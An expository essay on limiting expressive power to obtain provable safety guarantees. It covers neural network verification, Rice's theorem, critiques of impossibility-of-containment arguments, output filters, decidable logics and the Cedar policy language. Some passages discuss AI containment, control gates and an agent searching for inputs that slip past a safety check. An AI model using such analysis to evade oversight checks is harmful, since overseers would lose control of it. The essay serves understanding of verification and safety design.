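# Trading Expressive Power for Provable Guarantees in AI Safety

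## Expressive power and guarantees: the basic terms

Many AI safety proposals deliberately limit a system's expressive power in the hope of obtaining a guarantee about it. Expressive power is the range of behaviours, functions or statements that a language, a class of models or an agent design can represent. A guarantee is a proved statement that the system has some property in every case covered by stated assumptions, or that it fails with at most a stated probability. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether the limited system can still do the task its designers wanted it for.

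Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the practice of proving things about computer programs to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right number. Testing the routine would have shown only that it worked on the inputs someone tried. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply this criticism of testing to current practice, noting that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

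### The vocabulary of checking

A system, in what follows, is anything that turns inputs into outputs: a table, a formula, a trained network, a program. A property is something true or false of a system, such as "it never drives the pressure past the limit". A specification is the precise statement of a property, precise enough for a proof. It usually has two parts, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. For a neural network f, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the question as

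∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

that is, every input that meets P gives an output that meets Q. A single input that meets P and whose output breaks Q is a counterexample, and it settles the matter.

Many requirements cannot be specified in this way. Nobody can mathematically define what it is to recognise a cat in a photograph, which, as Albarghouthi remarks, is the whole reason for using a network on the task. People can still state narrower properties, such as that changing a few pixels does not change the label. Specification languages can also have too little expressive power. The annual competition for neural network verifiers long used a format that could describe only one network at a time. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a more expressive version arrived only in 2026.

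A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and reports whether the system satisfies it. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that satisfies it. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting every system, or complete by approving every system, including those that violate the specification. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They overestimate the set of outputs a network can produce, and when the overestimate is too loose they return "don't know" about a property that holds, as *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network outputs, describes. The competition's organisers treat a wrong verdict as much worse than an inconclusive one. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

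A neural network is a graph of simple arithmetic steps. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results, and applies an activation function. This function is very often the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the fixed numbers from examples. With enough nodes, such a network can approximate any continuous function.

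A reinforcement learning agent works in a loop with its environment, which is whatever it acts on. It receives an observation, chooses an action by a rule called its policy, and then receives the next observation. The policy may be a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards, where a reward is a number that scores an action in a situation. Because each action changes what the agent encounters next, properties of agents tend to concern whole sequences of events.

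### One pump controller, built four ways

Take a pump that keeps a pipe under pressure. A sensor reports the pressure as a 12-bit number, so the reading x is a whole number from 0 to 4,095, and the top of the scale is the pressure limit. Once per cycle the controller reads x and orders a rise of u(x) units. Assume that the sensor rounds up, so that the true pressure is never above the reading, that nothing except the pump raises the pressure, and that the pump never delivers more than the order. Then a pipe that starts within the limit stays within it for good, provided that

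x + u(x) ≤ 4095 for every x from 0 to 4095.

That inequality is the specification. How hard it is to check depends on how the engineer writes u.

As a lookup table, the controller has 4,096 rows. The checker does one addition and one comparison per row, and the check is sound and complete. The table can hold any function of x, so a controller that needs only the present reading loses no expressive power. But adding a second 12-bit sensor increases the table to about 16.8 million rows, and adding a third increases it to about 69 billion.

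A linear rule takes almost no space. Let u(x) = 0.4 × (4095 − x). The sum x + u(x) is then 1638 + 0.6x, a straight line, which must be highest at one of its ends. The checker therefore needs to compute only two values, 1638 at the bottom and 4095 at the top. Extra sensors add little work because the checker can pick the worse end for each one separately. But a linear rule has a single slope, so it cannot fill hard at low pressure and then switch to a different slope halfway up.

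One ReLU is enough for that:

u(x) = 0.1 × (4095 − x) + 0.8 × max(0, 2000 − x).

Below 2,000 the second term adds extra push, and above 2,000 it is zero. The checker splits the range into two cases, finds a straight line in each, and tests the ends. The highest sums are 2,209.5 and 4,095, so the rule passes. Each further ReLU can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which describes an early verifier for such networks, points out that n ReLUs may produce 2ⁿ cases. Good verifiers skip most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems that no known method always solves quickly.

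This search is unnecessary for one 12-bit sensor, because the engineer could run the network on all 4,096 readings. A network is useful when the inputs are many or continuous and a table of every case would be too large to store.

An arbitrary program can do still more. It can keep a record of past readings, estimate how worn the pump is and adjust its orders. The output then no longer depends only on the present reading, so 4,096 checks no longer cover every case, and a loop in the program may run forever without producing an order. By Rice's theorem, questions of this kind about arbitrary programs are undecidable, meaning that no procedure always halts with the right answer. Some programs can still be proved correct, as Turing's factorial routine was. Ordinary networks avoid undecidability because they contain no open-ended loops.

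### The same choice in an aircraft

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, poses a large version of the pump problem. It uses measurements such as the distance, angle and speed of another aircraft to advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The original logic is stored in lookup tables. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) report that each of five tables takes up 944 MB, too much for the small onboard computers they tried.

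Neural networks shrink each table to about 0.5 MB. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 commonly used networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 per cent of states where it advises no turn, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it calls for one. Agreement was therefore lowest where the advice matters, although some of the mismatches may be mild, such as a weak left in place of a strong one.

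Their own replacement is a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit of the input at a time and merges branches that lead to the same results. It needs 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, reproduces the advice exactly at every state in the table, and lets a verifier check a property across all those states at once. However, the diagrams store only the final advice, not the score that the tables give each option. The full system combines those scores when two or more aircraft approach, so the diagrams can handle only a single approaching aircraft.

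### What a guarantee is relative to

Every guarantee is relative to a specification, and the specification can be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that Katz and colleagues had tested on the networks against the exact diagrams. Four failed on at least one of the five tables. One of the four concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and Katz and colleagues had proved a version of it for 41 of the 45 networks. Their version was about a score, which the diagrams do not contain, so the two may not match exactly. When a property fails, either the table gives bad advice in the states where it fails or the property itself is wrong. A verifier cannot determine which, because that depends on a human decision about what the system should do.

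A guarantee also depends on a model of the system's surroundings, which the literature on guaranteed safe AI calls a world model. The pump proof assumed a sensor that never reads low. If the sensor drifts and reads ten units low, it reports a true pressure of 4,095 as 4,085, and the linear rule adds 4 more units. The pressure then passes the limit, even though the proof contains no error, because its assumption about the sensor no longer holds.

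The computer that runs the system can also behave differently from the model. Most network verifiers model the network's calculations with exact real numbers, but computers round. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that searches for inputs on which the running network violates a property that a verifier had certified.

### Excluding harm and making it checkable

A restriction can help in two ways. The first is by excluding harmful behaviour, which means that the behaviour cannot occur or, in the case of a trained agent, that training never rewards it. For example, if the owner of the pipe buys a pump too weak to reach the pressure limit at full power, even a badly written controller cannot do damage, and an inspector needs to check only the pump's rating.

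Requiring a linear rule still allows harmful rules, but two additions are enough to expose them. For example, u(x) = 0.4 × (5000 − x) is linear, and at a reading of 4,095 it drives the pressure to 4,457. Unlike a restriction that excludes harmful rules, this one gives no protection until somebody runs the check and acts on the result.

Real designs mix the two. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) pair a network for a simplified collision avoidance system with a small table that holds the right answer for every state the network gets wrong. They present this as correctness built into the architecture instead of verified afterwards, but to fill the table they had to run the network on every state of a grid, which had 53,792 states for each horizontal network and just over four million for each vertical one. The design therefore depends on exhaustive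 checking to rule out errors, and it rules them out only at the grid points, with nothing proved about the readings in between.

Claims to rule out errors can also be weaker than they first appear. In *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, Nye (2025) presents networks whose structure makes logical violations "mathematically impossible". But in the trainable version, the unit that computes "and" matches its truth table only in the limit, as a sharpness setting, β, goes to infinity. At β = 10, Nye's formula allows an error of up to about 0.7 per cent.

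The distinction is harder to apply to a calculator. Suppose the pump has no automatic controller, and an operator types the reading into a calculator with no network connection, then copies the answer into the pump's live control panel. The missing connection excludes any direct signal from the calculator to the pump, but an operator who copies every answer without checking it still passes on the wrong ones, a few seconds later. Dalrymple and colleagues separate specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about the outcomes of those outputs. The calculator never sends the pump a command, by construction, but this doesn't guarantee that its answers never lead to excess pressure.

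Cutting the connection still excludes some harms, since the calculator cannot act while the operator is asleep or issue a thousand orders a second. Other harms remain possible, but the operator can check for them by adding each answer to the reading and comparing the sum with 4,095. This check is easy because a specification for a single answer exists. Checking a chatbot's advice would not be easy. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues think a robust formal definition would need a very detailed world model. The operator could read every word and still not know whether the advice was harmful. Whether cutting a connection excludes a harm therefore depends on the harm and on what people do with the answers.

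### What the proposals restrict

Safety proposals of this kind put their limits in five main places.

- The implementation language. Programmers write the system in a language that leaves out, say, open-ended loops, so that a verifier can always finish. Bad programs remain possible and become detectable.
- The network. Designers keep it small, or choose a structure that gives the verifier fewer cases to search.
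- The output channel. An oracle AI can act only by answering questions, and a tool AI only computes and displays results for a person to use. Both aim at exclusion, and both meet the problem of the operator with the calculator.
- The training objective. Developers train a myopic agent on immediate or near-term reward alone, so that a harmful plan with a distant payoff earns it nothing. The agent may still be able to carry out such a plan.
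- The permitted actions. The hardware may be incapable of the dangerous ones, like the weak pump, or a gate may let an action through only after a verifier has approved it. The gate is only as good as its specification and its model of what the action will do.

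## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

No verifier can work on every program, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If one could, engineers would have no need to limit a system, because they could write it in any language and check it afterwards. Rice's theorem does not imply that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of an advanced AI, though some writers on AI safety have concluded that it does.

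### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs and on whether the program halts. "Never orders a rise past the limit" is a semantic property, while "contains no loop" is a property of the program's text, so a checker can settle it by reading that text.

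The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing showed that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code, then loops forever if the procedure predicts it will stop and stops otherwise, so the prediction would always be wrong.

Now suppose that somebody has a checker for a non-trivial semantic property S. Let Loop be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that Loop lacks S. (If Loop has S, the same proof works for the property of lacking S.) Because S is non-trivial, some program G has it. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, write a new program P that does two things with any input x:

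1. It runs T on I and ignores the result.
2. It then runs G on x.

If T halts on I, P gives the same outputs as G and so has S. If T never halts on I, P never runs G, so it behaves like Loop and lacks S. Checking whether P has S would therefore solve the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist.

### The argument against guaranteed safety

The impossibility argument usually runs as follows.

1. Safety is a non-trivial property of a system's behaviour.
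2. An advanced AI can run arbitrary programs.
3. No verifier decides such a property correctly for all programs.
4. Therefore nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI is safe.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021). They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world. To contain it, a control program must block the run if running R on D would harm people, and allow it otherwise. For the proof, they construct a program, HaltHarm, that first runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that does harm in finite time. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts, so a program that could predict harm in every case could also solve the halting problem.

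The undecidability proof is correct, but it rules out only a single method that gives the correct verdict on every program. A developer needs a proof about one program and can choose which one. In any given system of axioms, some safe programs have no proof of safety. A developer who runs only programs proven safe must do without those, which may be a real loss, but will not run a harmful program. In verification terms, Alfonseca and colleagues require containment to be both sound and complete, but preventing harm requires only soundness.

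One could object that choosing the program does not help, because the proof keeps R fixed and varies only its input. If the chosen system can itself run any program, its behaviour on a given input may be undecidable. But the proof also assumes that R's language contains the operation HarmHumans(), and a system can run any program and still lack the physical means to cause harm. For example, if a pump is too weak to reach the pressure limit at full power, the pressure stays within the limit even when the pump's controller is a universal computer that runs whatever code it receives and nobody can predict all its orders.

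Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They dismiss it for superintelligence because they think a system that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change must use a language that can express any algorithm and must take in the state of the world. This requirement is a judgement about which systems are useful, and no theorem supports it. The language is a weak reason to dismiss verification, since people have proved many individual programs correct in such languages. The breadth of the input is a better reason, because someone has to model all of it before a proof can start.

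The busy beaver example now counts against the argument it was meant to illustrate. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts, and identifying one is undecidable in general. In 2016 there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024 a volunteer collaboration determined whether each five-state machine halts, with a computer-checked proof.

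The distinction is missing from the press coverage. The Max Planck Society's press release correctly reports that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm, but its title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the result does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

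### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that Rice's theorem prevents developers from checking whether an arbitrary AI has a desired property, but argue that developers can still build AIs guaranteed to have it. They propose starting from a finite set of models and operations that provably have the property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This can produce infinitely many systems, all with the property.

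Melo and colleagues show this for halting. A neural network layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, and so does any finite stack of layers, so both always halt. Loops remove that guarantee, and a language model generates text in a loop, piece by piece, until it emits an end marker. The marker might never come, so developers limit the number of steps. Agent software runs the model inside another loop, and Melo and colleagues want a limit on that one too.

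Safety is harder to preserve than halting when components are combined. Suppose three pumps share one pipe, and each follows the linear rule u(x) = 0.4 × (4095 − x), which passed its check when there was only one pump. At a reading of zero, each rule outputs 1,638 units, and the total of 4,914 exceeds the limit. The proof for each pump assumed that nothing else raises the pressure. Melo and colleagues require operations that preserve the property, but for alignment the only one they supply is a filter on outputs.

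They also say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but that is true only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. Suppose a program takes a whole number n of any size, runs T for n steps, and does something harmful if T has stopped by then. The program halts on every n, but it is harmless on every n only if T never halts. A general checker for such programs would therefore again solve the halting problem. If inputs are exactly L bits long, as in their neural network example, a checker can try all 2^L of them.

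The filter is the most useful part of the proposal because it doesn't require verifying the model. A judge function J(i, o) returns true if output o is acceptable for input i. The system runs the judge on each output and, if the judge rejects it, sends a substitute that the judge is known to accept. For the pump, the judge tests whether x + o ≤ 4095, and the substitute is an order of zero. The controller can then be any program, as long as a timer sends zero when the program takes too long. Expressive power alone therefore does not make containment impossible.

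The filter depends on having a safe substitute for every situation. Doing nothing is always safe for a pump, but not for an aircraft on a collision course. Someone must also write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. They also say that guaranteeing that a system halts does not guarantee that it is aligned.

They also suggest a softer way to make agents stop, though I would trust the timer more. The agent's utility would be R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward.

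 The utility guarantees a stop only if the agent really maximises it, whereas a timer works whatever the agent is trying to do.

### Finite memory

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking neither Turing's result nor Rice's theorem applies to them. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without new input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker can therefore decide whether the machine halts by waiting that long.

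Melo and colleagues reply that the checker would need a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. But the checker needs only enough memory to run two copies of the machine, one at double speed, because if the machine loops, the two copies will at some point be in the same state. The obstacle is time, since a machine with a million bits of memory (125 kilobytes) has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest designing for something nearer 2^80 steps, but even those would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 38 million years.

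The objection is therefore correct, but the task, though possible in principle, takes too much computation to carry out. Whether real systems can be checked in practice depends on how fast the required computation grows.

### NP-complete and coNP-complete

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size n of its input. They consider polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, manageable and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, unmanageable. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.

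The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" has a setting of the variables that makes it true. Any such setting is the evidence. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other NP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes this as a more compelling reason to believe that P ≠ NP than the many failed attempts to find such an algorithm.

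In the class coNP, every "no" answer has short evidence instead. The standard example is Tautology, the question of whether a formula is true under every setting of its variables. A single setting that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no". Tautology is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in coNP.

Safety verification follows the same pattern. For a fast system with inputs of fixed size, a counterexample is short evidence that the system is unsafe, so searching for one is an NP problem, and deciding whether the system is safe is the corresponding coNP problem. Both labels describe the hardest cases in a class, and many individual cases are easy.

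### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verification becomes intractable just as society comes to need it. A policy's alignment error is the share of inputs on which its output is unsafe. An architecture has expressiveness EXP(m) if, for any set of m inputs, it can implement every yes-or-no function on them. Yao's main theorem is that checking whether a policy's error is below a given threshold is coNP-complete for such architectures, for thresholds up to roughly 2^(−m). Yao adds that the check takes exponential time.

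The proof takes a formula with m variables and builds a policy that reads values for the variables, then acts safely if they make the formula true and unsafely otherwise. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is a tautology. Otherwise, it fails on at least one of its 2^m inputs, so its error is at least 2^(−m), and a verifier with an error threshold below that must detect the failure. This reduction works for any class of policies that can encode every formula compactly.

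The argument does not work for EXP(m) as Yao defines it. EXP(m) is the ability to fit any function on m inputs, but a formula with m variables has 2^m possible inputs. The definition therefore guarantees only formulas with about log₂ m variables, and a checker can try all m settings of those one by one. Yao's claim that verification becomes coNP-complete as soon as m passes about log₂ n also fails, because 2 log₂ n variables have only n² settings, which is polynomial in n.

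Yao also places a tolerance of one error in a billion inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof only covers tolerances up to about 2^(−m), which is already below one in a billion at m = 30 input bits, so it does not cover that tolerance for larger inputs. Deciding exactly whether a policy's error rate exceeds the tolerance may still be hard, but an approximate answer is easier to get. About three billion random tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below one in a billion. Yao objects to average-case reasoning because a capable system with the wrong goal would search for the rare inputs on which it fails. That is a fair reason to demand zero errors, and the hardness result does apply to that requirement.

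Yao also argues that safe policies are extremely rare, at most a fraction 2^(−2^m) of all policies, but this count assumes that exactly one function is safe. Even where safe functions are rare, the rarity need not matter, because nobody picks a controller at random. If the pump's orders are whole numbers from 0 to 4,095, fewer than one lookup table in 10^1,776 is safe, but an engineer can write a safe one in a minute and check its 4,096 rows.

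A stronger claim, that robustly safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, is false. Measure zero would mean that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being safe. But for the one-ReLU controller u(x) = max(0, b − w × x), every b from 1,490 to 1,510 is safe with every w from 0.39 to 0.41, even if the reading is off by 200 units, and these settings fill a rectangle with positive area. Yao's proof shows that a small change in the weights can reduce the safety margin, but a controller with a large margin remains safe after a small reduction. Yao extends the claim to every positive error tolerance, yet in Yao's experiment 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372 per cent) met a tolerance of 0.01.

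Two further theorems fail on simple examples. Yao states that for any list of alignment techniques there is a policy that none of them can fix. But one technique fixes every policy by replacing it with one that always gives a safe default output, and Melo and colleagues' filter is a more useful technique of the same kind. Yao also describes a hidden backdoor and claims that detecting it takes exponential effort. The backdoor fires on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it less than one time in a thousand.

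Checking policies that can encode arbitrary formulas remains coNP-hard. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about a whole class, and a developer can still build a policy in that class that is easy to check. The first way forward Yao lists is to limit expressive power until verification is feasible.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A coNP-complete problem does not necessarily take exponential time, even if P ≠ NP, because the hardest NP problems might take a time like 2^√n, which is far less than 2ⁿ. To rule this out, theorists assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions on three variables each, needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. Under a stronger version, SETH, the base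 of the exponential for k-SAT, which has k variables per condition, gets arbitrarily close to 2 as k grows.

Both hypotheses fell in October 2026. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in a time that is a polynomial multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

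Lower bounds that assumed either hypothesis are no longer supported. For example, ETH implies that finding the largest clique in a network of n points (the largest group of points that are all connected to one another) takes time exponential in n. Fortnow points out that such bounds may still be true, but they now need another argument.

NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results, including the NP-completeness of neural network verification and the sound part of Yao's reduction, still hold because they depend on translations between problems, not on the hypothesis. P versus NP remains open.

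Yao's exponential time claim is now false for policies that encode formulas of length proportional to m, since a checker can translate the search for a counterexample into 3-SAT with a number of variables proportional to m and solve it in time 2^o(m). For much longer formulas, the translation adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. Fortnow describes the same limit for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities and for which the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ time.

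A subexponential algorithm can also be impractical. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the new exponent equals n at 65,536 variables, so the algorithm saves nothing there, and the exponent is still three quarters of n at 2^64 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm behind the main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which records a new condition after each dead end to avoid repeating the mistake. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

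## Decidable logics and deliberately limited languages

Designers can avoid undecidable questions by choosing a language too weak to express them. Such a language is a decidable fragment of a richer logic, meaning that a single procedure halts with the right answer to every question written in it. Small changes to a language can make it decidable or undecidable, as in arithmetic.

### One formula in three kinds of arithmetic

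Take the formula ∃x: k · x = a, which means that some number x, multiplied by k, gives a.

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger studied whole numbers with addition and no multiplication. His language can still include 3 · x, which is short for x + x + x, but the multiplier must be a fixed number. The formula "there is an x such that 3 · x = a" means that a is divisible by 3. Presburger's procedure removes "there is" and "for every" one at a time and replaces each with a condition on the remaining variables, such as divisibility. To check the sentence "for every a, one of a, a + 1 and a + 2 is divisible by 3", the procedure needs to test only a = 0, 1 and 2, because divisibility by 3 repeats every three numbers.

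The procedure always halts, but it can be extremely slow. Fischer and Rabin, in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (1974), proved that every procedure needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of length n, where c is a positive constant. Unlike the lower bounds that assume ETH, this one relies on no unproved hypothesis. Verifiers mostly use a smaller part of the language that allows "there is" but never mixes it with "for every", which makes the problem only NP-complete. The pump's linear rule falls in this part. Its specification, multiplied by five, is 5x + 2(4095 − x) ≤ 20475, and the verifier checks whether there is a reading that violates it.

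If k is a variable, the formula means "k divides a", which is enough to define prime numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to encode any finite list of numbers using only addition and multiplication. The successive states of a running program form such a list, so "program T halts on input I" can be written as a formula, and a decision procedure for the language would solve the halting problem. Whole-number arithmetic with multiplication but no addition is decidable, so the combination of the two operations makes this language undecidable.

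Over the real numbers, the same formula is easy again. If k is not zero, x = a/k works, and if k is zero, a must be zero, so the formula reduces to "k ≠ 0 or a = 0". Alfred Tarski proved that every formula about real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison reduces in this way, and published the method in *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* (1948). The language cannot define the whole numbers within the reals, so it cannot encode a program's states. For the pump, an engineer could ask which values of w make the rule u(x) = w × (4095 − x) safe at every reading. Presburger's language cannot express w × x, but Tarski's method gives the answer, w ≤ 1. The general methods in use can still take doubly exponential time in the number of variables.

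### The tradeoff in knowledge representation

AI researchers met the same problem in the 1980s, in languages for describing concepts. Brachman and Levesque, in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), studied subsumption, which is whether one description covers everything another covers. For example, "person with a child" subsumes "doctor with a child" if every doctor is a person. The smaller of their two languages could join descriptions with "and", require that someone has at least one child, and require that all of someone's children fit a description. A procedure could compare two descriptions in this language piece by piece, in time proportional to the square of their length.

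They then added one construct, which restricts a relation to certain cases, so that a description can mention "children who have a job" as well as "children". Subsumption became coNP-hard. To see why, suppose a description covers parents for whom every child with a job is happy, and every child whose jobs are all fulfilling is happy. All the children of these parents must be happy, because the first rule covers those with a job and the second covers those without one, who have no unfulfilling jobs. Neither rule gives this result alone, so the procedure has to split the children into cases, and each further pair of rules can double the number of combinations.

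Levesque and Brachman drew a general conclusion in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1985). Their argument has three premises:

1. A larger program calls the representation system and relies on its answers.
2. The program therefore needs every answer to be correct and to arrive in time, whatever the query.
3. Some constructs make the worst case too slow for this.

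A system for critical applications should therefore leave those constructs out. They did not think one language was best for every purpose, and they treated databases and logic programs as different compromises between expressive power and speed.

Doyle and Patil rejected this conclusion in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991). They assumed that a general-purpose system must let people define the concepts their applications need, and argued that the restricted languages were too weak for this. They also argued that a system should be judged by its overall usefulness to users, including the value of its answers and the time spent waiting for them, rather than by its worst-case time. A slow answer to a rare query may be worth the wait, but users get no answer from even a fast system if they can't express their query in its language. Doyle and Patil recommended using full languages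 with approximate reasoning, and deciding how long to reason by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks.

Which argument is stronger depends on the use. A doctor consulting a medical database can wait or rephrase the question, so a rare slow query does little harm. But an attacker, or an agent looking for a way around a safety check, may deliberately choose the worst query. Levesque and Brachman's second premise is therefore much more plausible for safety checks.

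Later work in medicine also weakened the claim that restricted languages are too weak for real applications. The description language EL can express "some child is" but not "all children are", and deciding whether one EL concept falls under another (subsumption) takes polynomial time. EL is expressive enough for most of SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with more than 300,000 concepts. But users of OWL 2, a standard language for web data, chose much more expressive power even though reasoning can take extremely long in the worst case, and its reasoning programs handle many of the descriptions people write.

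### Languages in which every program halts

Programming languages can be restricted in a similar way. In a total language, every program halts on every input. Manuel Blum showed in *On the Size of Machines* (1967) that this restriction can make programs enormously longer. For any total language that can store finite tables, and any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a function that has a program of length at most s in a general-purpose language but whose shortest program in the total language is longer than f(s).

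The proof builds a general program D that contains the number s. D lists every program in the total language of length up to f(s). On input i, D runs the i-th program on i and returns the result plus one. This run always finishes because the language is total. On inputs beyond the end of the list, D returns zero. D disagrees with every program on the list, so any equivalent program in the total language must be longer than f(s). D consists of a fixed amount of code plus the digits of s, so its length is less than s when s is large. The total language can still express the function as a finite table followed by zeros, but the table is very large because it has one entry for each program on the list.

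Nobody needs this particular function, and the theorem does not imply that useful programs grow so much. David Turner argued for total languages in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). In his design, a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input, so a checker can confirm from the program text that it halts. Ordinary algebra then applies to programs, because the language rejects definitions such as loop(n) = 1 + loop(n). A general language allows that definition, and subtracting loop(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1. In a total language, the order of evaluation also no longer affects the result.

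Turner responded to two objections to total languages. The first is that an operating system must run forever, which Turner handled by treating its output as an endless stream and requiring only that each next item arrive after finitely many steps. The second is that no total language can express every computable function. Turner replied that the missing functions hardly matter in practice, because the language still covers every function that can be proved to halt in standard arithmetic. Programmers must still rewrite some familiar algorithms. The usual version of quicksort, for instance, calls itself on lists that are shorter than the input but are not direct parts of it, so the checker rejects it.

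Halting is also a weak guarantee, since a program that is guaranteed to halt may still run for longer than the age of the universe. Restricted languages used in practice therefore tend to limit running time as well.

### Cedar: a language for permissions

Cedar is a language for authorisation, which means deciding who may do what in a shared system. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cedar* how the language's designers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and elsewhere chose its features so that a solver can answer questions about every possible request. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a principal (whoever makes the request) to take an action on a resource, under stated conditions. The system allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

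Cedar's designers left out loops and any operation that changes stored data. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that a decision takes at most about n² steps, and usually about n, because there are no loops, and that policies can run in any order because they can't change data. Cedar also lacks the recursive rules of Rego, a rival language. Rego builds on Datalog, in which it is undecidable whether two programs are equivalent, so Cutler and colleagues expect that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build.

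Cedar at first allowed multiplication only by a constant, as Presburger's arithmetic does. The designers removed this limit in March 2024. *General multiplication in Cedar* (2024) explains that the solver treats Cedar's integers as strings of 64 bits, and that multiplying two variables takes the solver little more work than multiplying a variable by a constant. There are only finitely many such integers, so general multiplication does not make the language undecidable. In exchange, the designers gave up the option of making unlimited integers the default.

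Contributors apg and khieta (2024) proposed a date type for Cedar with separate fields for year, month, day and time. Another contributor objected that it would make analysis undecidable. Cedar allows sets of any type, and ensuring that every date in a set is valid would require a "for every" condition. The version Cedar later adopted stores a date as a single count of milliseconds, so there are no separate fields to check.

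#### How the solver checks policies

Cedar's compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that extends SAT solving to numbers, text and sets. Suppose an administrator rewrites a set of policies and wants to know whether the permissions have changed. The compiler produces a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some request is allowed under one version and denied under the other. If the solver finds a solution, the tool turns it into an example of such a request.

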